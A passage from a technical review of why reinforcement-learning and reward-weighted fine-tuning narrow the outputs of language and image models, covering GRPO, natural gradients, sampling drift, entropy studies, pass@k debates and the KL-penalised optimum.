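The preference for reward compounds only if later rounds use samples from the updated model. If a developer draws one dataset from the reference model and weights each example by exp(τ·r(x)), the training target remains a tilt of strength τ, however long training continues. N rounds of fresh samples would give a tilt of strength Nτ.

ReST combines the two approaches. It samples a dataset from the current model, then fine-tunes on it several times with a rising reward threshold before sampling again. Repeated filtering shrinks a fixed dataset quickly. For example, keeping the top 10% three times in a row reduces 10,000 samples to 10, while drawing 10,000 new samples before each cut leaves 1,000 training examples in every round.

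STaR restarts from the pretrained model each round, but this does not prevent compounding, because the training data still come from the latest model and an exact fit reproduces those data regardless of the starting weights. Restarting could at most limit the build-up of fitting errors.

It is possible to use fresh samples without compounding. Denker, Padhy and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, accept samples with a probability that depends on the weight

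exp(r(x)/λ)·q(x)/p(x),

where p is the current model and λ sets the strength of the reward. Multiplying p by this weight cancels p, so every round aims for the same tilt of q, with strength 1/λ. Later rounds improve the approximation because more of their samples come from regions where the tilt has high probability. For images, Denker and colleagues calculate the ratio q/p along the whole denoising path.

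### Policy gradients and the exponential tilt

Policy-gradient methods change the model's parameters in small steps. They raise the log probability of a sampled output in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline such as the average reward. PPO (Schulman et al., 2017) estimates the baseline with a second network. GRPO (Shao et al., 2024) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Both methods usually take several steps on each batch and apply clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction away from its old value.

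To compare these methods with reward-weighting, give each output x its own parameter θ_x, called a logit, and let p(x) be proportional to exp(θ_x). This is the tabular softmax model. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to θ_x is

p(x)·(r(x) − E[r]).

The natural gradient, which Kakade applied to policies in 2001, multiplies this by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F. The matrix measures how strongly a change in the parameters affects the distribution. In the tabular model, F has p(x)·(1 − p(x)) on its diagonal and −p(x)·p(y) elsewhere. Multiplying F by the list of rewards gives p(x)·(r(x) − E[r]), which is the ordinary gradient. Undoing that multiplication returns the rewards themselves, apart from a constant that has no effect on a softmax. (F has no ordinary inverse because of this constant, so the exact definition uses a pseudoinverse.)

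A natural-gradient step of size η adds η·r(x) to each logit, so the new distribution is proportional to p(x)·exp(η·r(x)). This is exactly one round of reward-weighting with τ = η. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the general form of this update for a series of actions and identifies it with the multiplicative-weights method from online learning. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that no finite step reduces an output's probability to zero, while an infinitely large step would put all the probability on the best one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for language models when the objective also includes a KL penalty toward the reference model.

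### Why ordinary gradients help common outputs

PPO and GRPO normally use ordinary gradients, which scale each output's update by its probability p(x). Common outputs appear in more samples, so they receive more of the upward updates. If two outputs a and b have the same advantage A, an ordinary gradient step changes the logarithm of their probability ratio by η·A·(p(a) − p(b)), while a natural-gradient step leaves the ratio unchanged.

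The following example has two correct outputs with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. Both steps have size 1.

| Output | Start | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 0.400 | 0.585 | 0.497 |
| Rare correct | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.107 |
| Wrong | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.396 |
| Ratio of common to rare | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

An ordinary gradient can even lower the best output's probability relative to a worse one's. Suppose the best output has reward 1 and probability 1%, a second has reward 0.8 and probability 49%, and the rest have reward 0. The second output's logit initially rises about 33 times as fast as the best output's. Exponential reward-weighting would raise the best output's probability relative to the second's in every round.

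Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what this does to GRPO over many steps. Among the correct solutions, the one that was most common at the start eventually takes all the probability. Wrong solutions become more evenly spread as they disappear, because the most common one loses probability fastest. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, include sampling noise in their analysis. They prove that, given several equally good outputs and one bad one, a model trained with a small enough step size and no KL penalty converges to a single good output with probability 1. The result covers both GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method.

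The reward does not counteract this. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that once all the probability is on correct outputs, no gradient favours one way of dividing it among them over another.

In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) reach a different conclusion about GRPO from Rad and colleagues. In their analysis, correct solutions keep their relative proportions under GRPO, apart from random drift, whereas STaR collapses onto a single solution. The conclusions differ because the two papers model the updates differently. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar give every correct output the same logit gain under GRPO, as a natural gradient would, but under STaR they make the gain proportional to the output's share of the correct answers. An ordinary softmax gradient makes the gain proportional to that share in both algorithms, so the account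 by Rad and colleagues is closer to how people run GRPO. The behaviour of filtered fine-tuning also depends on whether it takes a few gradient steps or refits the distribution completely.

Even when collapse is certain, it may be slow. If all the responses in a group are correct, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and learns nothing from them. The model is therefore pulled toward its leading solution only while it still makes mistakes. In the equations that Rad and colleagues derive for a perfect verifier, the error rate eventually falls like 1/t² after t steps, so the pull weakens like 1/t. On a prompt that it soon masters, the model could keep several solutions for a very long time.

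Rad and colleagues also show that clipping has no first-order effect when steps are small. It can matter in practice, where some probabilities change a lot within a batch. When Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, RAFT reached an average accuracy of 52.3%. Adding both clipping and a correction for how the model had changed since generating the samples raised this to 56.1%, but adding the correction alone gave worse results than plain RAFT.

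GRPO reached 56.3%, so training on wrong answers as well added little accuracy. RAFT learned faster for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but GRPO then overtook it, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to RAFT's rapid loss of entropy. Training only on correct answers shifts probability away from all other outputs, including good ones that were not in the batch. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer shifts probability to other outputs, and *e3* (2025) proves in a simplified model that such negative gradients can raise entropy.

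### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This keeps the typical advantage around 1, whereas without it the updates would shrink as rewards become similar. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that in a group of two, the advantages then depend only on which reward is higher. Scores of 0.80 and 0.81 give advantages of −1 and +1, just as scores of 0 and 1 do.

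Dividing each round's rewards by their current standard deviation separates outputs with nearly equal rewards much faster than fixed exponential weights do. In the earlier example of two equally likely outputs whose rewards differ by 0.01, the better output needed 100 rounds at τ = 1 to reach a probability of 73%. With this division, it reaches 88% after one round, because the standard deviation is 0.005 at the start.

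The effect is even stronger for continuous outputs near a smooth peak. Under an ideal tilt of strength s, the rewards there have a standard deviation proportional to 1/s. Dividing the rewards by this standard deviation makes each round add an amount proportional to s, so the strength grows exponentially instead of linearly. Entropy then falls by a constant amount each round, instead of each time the number of rounds doubles. Some implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this limits the growth only when the rewards are almost identical. If the remaining differences are mostly errors in the reward model, training amplifies those errors too.

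With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes how much weight each prompt gets. If a model solves a problem with probability c, the standard deviation is √(c(1 − c)), which is 0.5 at c = 50% and 0.1 at c = 99% or 1%. The division therefore raises the weight of a problem solved 99% or 1% of the time about fivefold relative to one solved half the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds this effect in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, where GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while a variant without the division stalled.

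Groups with identical rewards limit the effect because they give no training signal. If each response is right with probability c, a group of G independent responses is entirely right or entirely wrong with probability c^G + (1 − c)^G, which is 92% for c = 99% and G = 8. Continuous scores from a learned reward model rarely tie, so they seldom limit the effect in this way. Xiong and colleagues found that normalising rewards had little effect on accuracy, but they used right-or-wrong rewards. With learned scores, the effect on diversity could be much larger.

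### Drift from finite batches

Diversity can disappear even when every output has the same reward. Suppose each round draws B outputs for a prompt and refits the model to exactly those outputs. Let D be the probability that two draws from the model differ. Drawing twice from the new model means picking twice from the B samples. With probability 1/B, both picks are the same sample and cannot differ. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability D. On average,

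D_new = (1 − 1/B)·D.

Diversity halves in about 69 rounds with B = 100, but would halve in two or three with B = 4, the number of responses per prompt that Xiong and colleagues used. Rare outputs disappear first. An output with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100, and if it is absent, an exact refit sets its probability to zero, so it can never return. A neural network seldom assigns a probability of exactly zero, but the practical result can be similar because regions that the model no longer samples provide no gradient, as Liu and colleagues note for image models.

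Small steps slow drift more than they slow selection. If each round moves the model only a fraction α of the way toward the batch frequencies, it multiplies D by 1 − α²/B. With B = 100, D takes about 6,900 rounds to halve at α = 0.1, compared with 69 at α = 1. Selection slows only in proportion to α, so ten times as many rounds at α = 0.1 produce roughly the same selection with a tenth of the drift.

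Drift also affects which output remains when rewards are nearly equal. With exact refitting, B = 100 and τ = 1, selection and drift have similar strength when the rewards differ by about 0.01. If two outputs with that difference start equally likely, a standard approximation from population genetics gives the better one a 73% chance of taking over. With a difference of 0.1, it is almost certain to take over.

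GRPO makes no update when all rewards are equal, so its drift comes from groups that mix right and wrong answers, where chance determines which correct solutions appear. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated a model with eight correct and four incorrect solutions. With a batch size of 16, one correct solution typically dominated after about 4,700 steps, while with 64 none did within 5,000. They interpret this as neutral drift, but the idealised GRPO update they list has no sampling noise. The result therefore probably comes from their sampled version, whose ordinary gradient also helps common solutions.

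The sampling settings can introduce a systematic bias as well. People often generate training data at a temperature below 1, which exaggerates differences in token probability, or exclude unlikely tokens. Refitting to such data narrows the model even when all outputs receive equal rewards. For a one-token output, a temperature of 0.9 raises the ratio of two probabilities to the power 1/0.9 in each round, so ten exact refits turn a ratio of 1.5 into 3.2. The effect is less predictable with policy gradients. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) shows that a mismatch between the sampling settings and the model being trained can raise or lower entropy, depending on the settings.

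### Shared parameters

Most of these analyses give each output its own logit. In a neural network, outputs share parameters, and a small step that raises the log probability of x also changes that of another output y. The change is approximately

η·A(x)·⟨∇ ln p(x), ∇ ln p(y)⟩,

where A(x) is the advantage of x and the brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. Texts with similar wording are likely to have similar gradients, so they tend to rise or fall together. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives how a policy-gradient step changes entropy in the tabular case, but notes that the corresponding expression for a transformer is much more complex.

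Sharing parameters across outputs can slow the loss of diversity. If the probabilities of two paraphrases always rise and fall together, a small difference in reward cannot separate them. Good outputs missing from a batch can also gain probability from similar ones in it, which reduces the number lost to random drift from sampling.

Narrowing can also be much faster when a model can only approximate the ideal update. Consider a model that chooses two symbols independently, each A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Only AA and BB are correct. The ideal filter would keep them in their original ratio, 69% to 31%, but this model cannot represent that distribution because it cannot link the two choices. When it refits to the correct samples, it sets the probability of A to 0.69 in both positions. The next three rounds raise this to 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998, so BB almost disappears even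 though it is as good as AA. A language model avoids this failure because it can make the second symbol depend on the first. But it uses the same weights for every prompt, so a style that earns slightly more reward on many prompts can spread to others where it has no advantage.

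## Measured loss of diversity in language and image models

### Narrowing within and across prompts

If a rewarded style spreads from one prompt to others, a model's outputs for different prompts should become more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested for this and for a loss of diversity among outputs for the same prompt. They used the language model LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate reference summaries. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then used PPO to raise a learned preference score, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 toward the SFT model. Best-of-16 left the SFT model unchanged, drew 16 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score.

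To measure how much summaries of the same post varied, the researchers had the SFT and RLHF models each write 16 summaries per post for 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, compared sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and had another model judge whether sentences contradicted or implied one another. The RLHF model's summaries of a post were much less varied in wording and embeddings than the SFT model's, but the contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference.

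Taking one summary per post measures diversity across prompts. RLHF reduced this too, but by much less. Best-of-16 was about as varied as SFT, or more so, in wording and embeddings, and Kirk and colleagues concluded that using the reward model could not by itself explain the loss. However, best-of-16 also selects less strongly than PPO, which weakens the comparison. It can multiply an output's probability by at most 16, whereas the ideal optimum at β = 0.05 is a tilt of strength 20, which multiplies the probability ratio of two summaries one reward point apart by almost 500 million. PPO probably stopped well short of that optimum, but it still selected more strongly than best-of-16.

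RLHF's extra loss of diversity did not come with better summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16 summaries beat the reference summaries more often than RLHF summaries did.

Two other results are harder to interpret. Raising the KL coefficient lowered performance, as expected, but it also lowered variety among responses to the same prompt, even though the theoretical optimum moves closer to the more varied SFT model. Kirk and colleagues also saw no meaningful differences in diversity on a second task, instruction following. They suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, did not work well on long answers.

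### Entropy and accuracy during training

Unlike Kirk and colleagues, who measured finished models, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked token entropy throughout training in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, using right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then kept falling toward zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain. By step 800, both figures were above 93%.

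Within each run, a simple curve related validation accuracy R to token entropy H:

R = −a·exp(H) + b.

The coefficients a and b depend on the model and the training data. The slope of accuracy against entropy is −a·exp(H), so a given loss of entropy comes with a larger gain in accuracy when entropy is higher. A fall from 1 nat to 0.5 corresponds to a gain of 1.07a, and a fall from 0.5 to 0 to a gain of 0.65a. At zero entropy accuracy reaches b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling.

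The curve, when fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Different reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, and its coefficients changed smoothly with model size.

A good fit does not show that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. During a normal run, entropy falls and accuracy rises smoothly, so a curve with two free coefficients could fit well even if entropy and accuracy were only loosely connected. Testing for a causal link requires changing entropy separately. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped,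 recovered and then fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, kept rising and overtook the run without the bonus, which had plateaued early.

The ceiling therefore applies only to a particular training recipe. Cui and colleagues partly allow for this, since they restrict the curve to runs without entropy control and note that other groups have seen different patterns. They also attribute the ceiling to how entropy behaves in language models, not to an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

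### Which tokens lower entropy

Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a covariance. For a natural-gradient step of size η, the change in entropy at a given point in the text is approximately

−η·Cov(log p, A),

where p is a token's probability and A its advantage. This is the earlier identity for the exponential tilt in another form, because −Cov(r, log q) − s·Var(r) equals −Cov(r, log p_s). For an ordinary gradient, p·A replaces A. Entropy falls when the tokens that do better than average are already the likely ones. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, with whole responses in place of tokens, the covariance stayed positive throughout and rose and fell with the speed of the entropy loss. It was higher for easy prompts than for hard ones.

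Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, dispute this estimate. They argue that it assumes the same entropy for every prompt in a batch, which is rarely true. Their own formula includes clipping and the entropy at each point in the text. The direction of the change depends on whether a token's probability is above or below exp(−H), where H is the entropy at that point:

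| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

With an entropy of 0.5 nats, for example, "likely" means a probability above 61%.

In GRPO runs on three models, the rank correlation with the measured change in entropy was only 0.04 to 0.08 for the covariance estimate, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for the formula of Hao and colleagues. The two papers probably conflict less than this suggests, since Cui and colleagues compared averages over the course of training while Hao and colleagues tested changes at individual tokens. A rough estimate can follow the average trend but fail at individual tokens. Even the newer formula had a Pearson correlation of about 0.4 with the measured changes, so a straight-line fit would explain less than a fifth of their variance.

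Jin and colleagues offer a simpler account, attributing entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. *EntroPIC* (2025) similarly proves that training on positive samples lowers entropy and training on negative samples raises it. Hao and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments, where entropy collapsed quickly when they trained on correct responses alone and stayed high when they trained on wrong ones alone.

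Most sampled tokens are likely ones, so rewarding them usually lowers entropy and penalising them usually raises it. The two effects do not cancel, because models tend to be more confident when they are right. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model gave correct responses a higher average log probability per token than wrong ones, which is the positive covariance that Cui and colleagues describe.

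GRPO training then weakened that link. The model assigned higher probabilities to both correct and wrong responses, and the gap between them narrowed, so its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right (miscalibration). Jin and colleagues also varied the weight on entropy directly. Penalising entropy worsened the miscalibration and rewarding entropy reduced it, which is stronger causal evidence than a correlation from a single run.

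### Whether protecting entropy helps

Cui and colleagues found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) that an ordinary entropy bonus did not solve entropy collapse. According to a blog summary with the same title, a KL penalty toward the reference model was also ineffective. Cui and colleagues instead targeted the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov removes some of these tokens from the gradient, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to them.

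verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the training library that the group used, gives the results on seven mathematics benchmarks. Clip-higher is an earlier remedy that raises the upper clipping limit, so that unlikely tokens in correct responses can gain more probability.

| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 21.8% | 16.2% |
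| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% | 35.6% | 22.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 32.3% | 22.7% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 36.8% | 30.8% |

Once entropy under plain GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. KL-Cov raised average accuracy by 2 points for the 7B model and 6.4 points for the 32B model. On AIME 2024, however, Clip-higher alone produced almost all of the improvement.

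*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The methods' accuracy ranking did not follow their entropy, and it changed with model size and benchmark. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy at 3B and KL-Cov at 7B. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7B model trained with it still solved 71% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems.

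Clip-Cov also failed in one 7B run, where accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every response was wrong, most groups had identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, similarly reports that Clip-Cov slows some collapses without preventing them. In a few of its runs, low entropy accompanied useful improvement.

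Jin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy. It lay between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks, and was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark outside the training data. Falling token entropy is a useful warning that the model is exploring less and less, but these results give little reason to maximise entropy for its own sake.

### The dispute over pass@k

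Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR typically narrows the set of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. In their comparisons, trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On this view, training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, but the model loses some solutions that it used to find occasionally.

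Some later measurements also show higher reward or single-attempt accuracy alongside lower pass@64. When Jin and colleagues increased the number of gradient steps per batch from one to four, the reward on training problems rose, but average pass@64 fell on both familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks. Entropy correlated more strongly with pass@64 than with average accuracy on four of their five mathematics benchmarks, with correlations of up to 0.59. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7B model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, had the best single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 at 77.2%. Its pass@64 was 92.6%, against 94.0% for KL-Cov and 94.8% for a method called EP-GRPO, which are differences of 7 and 11 problems out of 500.

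Other results suggest that the narrowing comes from how people run the training. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that clipping, which limits changes in probability, could be a central cause. In its mathematics experiments, removing the upper limit raised entropy, while removing the lower limit reduced it. Jin and colleagues likewise prevented collapse by raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times a token's old probability.

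*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, 2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage and reports better pass@k, even for extremely large k. The method's effect on entropy is less clear. Hao and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that once entropy started to decline, it fell faster than under plain GRPO. Tokens with high entropy tend to change the most, so giving them extra weight speeds up any rise or fall in entropy that is already under way.

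Pass@k at large k is also an imperfect test of ability, because lucky guesses can raise it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Real models do not guess uniformly, but some of the base models' advantage may come from lucky answers.

Whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model depends partly on what "cannot solve" means. A language model gives almost every text some positive probability, so the phrase has to mean that solutions are too rare to turn up in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. Its pass@256 is 0.03%, and most people would say that it cannot solve the problem. If training raised the success rate to 50%, they would probably say that the model had learned something new, even though the ideal update had only multiplied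 a probability.

If a model solves a problem once in a million samples, training with eight samples per visit to that problem would need about 125,000 visits on average to find the first success. Training on easier problems can shorten the search, because it updates the same parameters and can make the hard problem's solution more likely before it is ever sampled. There is therefore good evidence that common recipes for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) narrow a model's coverage, at least on the benchmarks tested, but this evidence does not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can reach.

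### Image models

Image studies show larger losses, although their measures are not comparable with token entropy. The opening example of Stable Diffusion 3.5 comes from Liu and colleagues' comparison of several training methods, including their own, DRIFT, which modifies GRPO. DRIFT draws twice as many images as it needs and trains on a half with similar rewards, leaving out images with unusual ones. It also adds noise to the prompt during training and gives a bonus to images that differ from others in their group.

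The table gives the results with PickScore as the reward. DreamSim is the average distance between images. Recall measures how much of the pretrained model's range the fine-tuned model still covers, so the pretrained model scores 1.

| Model | Method | Reward | DreamSim | Vendi score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pretrained | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 | 0.20 |
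| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 | 0.29 |
| | DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Pretrained | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| | GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 | 0.07 |
| | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 | 0.08 |
| | DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 | 0.17 |

Liu and colleagues attribute collapse both to the objective and to training on samples from the current model. The table especially supports the second explanation. GRPO lost more variety than DRIFT and still ended with a much lower reward. It had narrowed onto images that scored well below the best available, so reaching a high reward does not fully explain the lost variety.

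DRIFT's advantage in diversity depends on the measure. Its bonus uses DreamSim distances. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its DreamSim score was 37% higher than that of GRPO with a KL penalty, but its Vendi score was only 3% higher and its recall 1% higher. With another reward, HPSv2, a competing method had a better Vendi score than DRIFT. DRIFT's Vendi scores were still about 40% lower than those of the pretrained models.

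*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) changed which denoising steps the training updates. Early steps influence the final image more, and some previous methods had updated only the late ones. iADD begins with 5 of the 20 steps and gradually adds the rest. While generating training images, it also drops unpromising candidates partway through and copies promising ones, which then develop differently.

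Neupane and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to match unusual prompts such as "a whale riding a bike", with CLIP's text-matching score as the reward. They measured diversity mainly with the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier labels each image confidently and gives different images different labels. Over 45 prompts, iADD raised the reward from 0.327 to 0.355 while the Inception Score fell from 1.351 to 1.324. This drop is much smaller than the halving of Vendi scores described above, but the Inception Score had little room to fall because its minimum is 1. They also reported each method at the checkpoint that best balanced reward and diversity, so the results leave out any further loss of diversity from longer training.

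On a smaller set of prompts about animals, they compared iADD with newer methods and added LPIPS, the average distance between images for the same prompt:

| Method | Reward | Inception Score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed Importance Guidance | 0.353 | 1.315 | 0.753 |
| iADD | 0.383 | 1.304 | 0.769 |
| BranchGRPO | 0.385 | 1.292 | 0.745 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 1.275 | 0.762 |
| iADD with GRPO | 0.413 | 1.294 | 0.778 |

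Annealed Importance Guidance, which adjusts generation without further training, ranked most varied by Inception Score but second least varied by LPIPS. Combining iADD with GRPO gave the highest reward and the highest LPIPS, but a lower Inception Score than iADD alone.

Neupane and colleagues also came close to measuring entropy itself. A deterministic image generator maps noise to images. The logarithm of how much it stretches or squeezes volume, averaged over the noise, gives the change in entropy from noise to images. After equal amounts of computation, a model trained on a few denoising steps at a time had about 1,600 nats more log volume than one trained on all of them, with a standard error of 437. This is only about 0.1 nats for each of the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's usual internal representation of an image. The comparison did not match the two models on reward, so part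 of the difference could arise because updating fewer steps changed the model less.

### Self-distillation

Diversity can also fall when training does not use the reward directly. In self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers a question, and the teacher, which is also given a correct solution, computes the probability of each token in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's. This gives feedback on every token, whereas a right-or-wrong reward gives one number for the whole answer.

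Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the ideal result for a fixed teacher. If q(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y, and q(y | d) its probability after seeing a correct demonstration d, the optimum is proportional to

q(y)·exp(E[ln(q(y | d)/q(y))]/(1 + β)),

where the average runs over demonstrations and β is the coefficient of a KL penalty. This is a tilt toward answers that resemble the demonstrations.

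Two correct answers generally do not keep their original proportions. Suppose one starts 1.5 times as likely as the other, and seeing a demonstration typically doubles the first answer's probability but leaves the second's unchanged. The ratio rises to 3 without a KL penalty and to 2.1 with β = 1, whereas an ideal RLVR update would have kept it at 1.5. When the student generates the demonstrations, they also tend to come from common answers, which favours those answers further.

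They compared self-distillation with GRPO on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, averaging over three runs:

| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation was more accurate on one attempt but gained much less from further attempts. Using three demonstrations per answer instead of one did not raise pass@16. These figures show that the model repeats its answers more, but they are weak evidence that it can solve fewer problems, because with four options per question, random guessing would reach a pass@16 of 99%.

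Nicolicioiu and colleagues avoided the guessing problem by testing models on finding paths through a graph. Each graph had several valid routes through different categories of objects, such as birds or fruits, so they could count the categories a model explored. Models trained with self-distillation explored the fewest. They also failed on harder graphs with some routes blocked, which models trained with GRPO solved more often when they had an extra reward for variety. Demonstrations from more varied models did not help, although the students solved the ordinary graphs well.

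Token entropy was an unreliable measure of diversity in both settings. On the science questions, self-distillation had higher token entropy than GRPO despite its lower pass@16. On the graphs, token entropy did not distinguish plain GRPO from GRPO with the variety reward, even though their routes clearly differed. Jin and colleagues found a strong link between entropy and the variety of responses, but they compared variants of GRPO on a single model. The link seems to hold better within one training recipe than between different ones.

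### Objective, optimisation and measurement

Most of these studies compare models before and after training, so their results combine several possible causes of lost diversity. With right-or-wrong rewards, even perfect training should lower entropy over all answers, because the wrong ones disappear. Token entropy and pass@k do not distinguish this harmless loss from a loss of variety among correct answers.

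Random rewards carry no information about which answers are good, so training on them isolates part of the effect of optimisation. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* uses them to show that clipping by itself changes entropy. Real rewards lower entropy further, which the paper attributes to the suppression of wrong reasoning. But real rewards also change which tokens reach the clipping limits, so the two effects may not be additive.

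The measured loss of diversity can vary with the metric, even for the same model and images. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with GRPO on PickScore, diversity fell 42% by DreamSim, 50% by Vendi score and 93% by recall. Recall also falls when images move outside the pretrained model's range without becoming more alike. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, CADS, a sampling method that involves no training, raised both the DreamSim and Vendi scores above those of the pretrained model, but its recall was only 0.70.

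Repeating a run with different random seeds could help to separate random drift from systematic bias. If drift from small batches decides which of several equally good answers takes over, the runs should often end on different answers. If ordinary gradients favour common answers, most runs should end on the one that was most common at the start. Accuracy averaged over three seeds cannot distinguish these cases, because runs may be equally accurate but give different solutions.

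Researchers can most easily isolate the objective's effect on diversity when rewards are right-or-wrong. An ideal update keeps correct answers in their original proportions, so researchers could compare the variety of equal numbers of correct answers from the pretrained and trained models. Any difference beyond sampling error would have to come from the training algorithm or the limits of the network. For a learned reward, they could draw from the pretrained model and accept each output with probability proportional to exp(s·r(x)), choosing s to match the trained model's mean reward. This requires many samples when the trained model's outputs are very rare under the pretrained one. Kirk and colleagues' best-of-16 comparison comes closest to such a test, but it did not compare the methods at equal reward.

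## The KL penalty to a fixed reference model

Repeated reward-weighting narrows the range of a model's outputs indefinitely. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model stops the narrowing while some variety remains, whereas a penalty toward a recent copy of the model only slows it.

### The penalised optimum

The penalised objective is

J(p) = E[r] − β·KL(p, q) = Σ p(x)·[r(x) − β·ln(p(x)/q(x))].

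Its maximum is the tilt of q with strength s = 1/β,

p*(x) = q(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

To prove this, take the logarithm of p* and solve for the reward, which gives r(x) = β·ln(p*(x)/q(x)) + β·ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

J(p) = β·ln Z − β·KL(p, p*).

The first term is the same for every p. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when p = p*, so p* is the unique maximum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and traces it to older work that treats control as statistical inference.

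In the four-output example, β = 0.5 gives s = 2, so the optimum is the distribution that unpenalised training reaches after two rounds at τ = 1:

| Distribution | Mean reward | KL from q | J at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| After 2 rounds (s = 2) | 2.16 | 0.96 | 1.67 |
| After 10 rounds (s = 10) | 2.49 | 2.22 | 1.38 |
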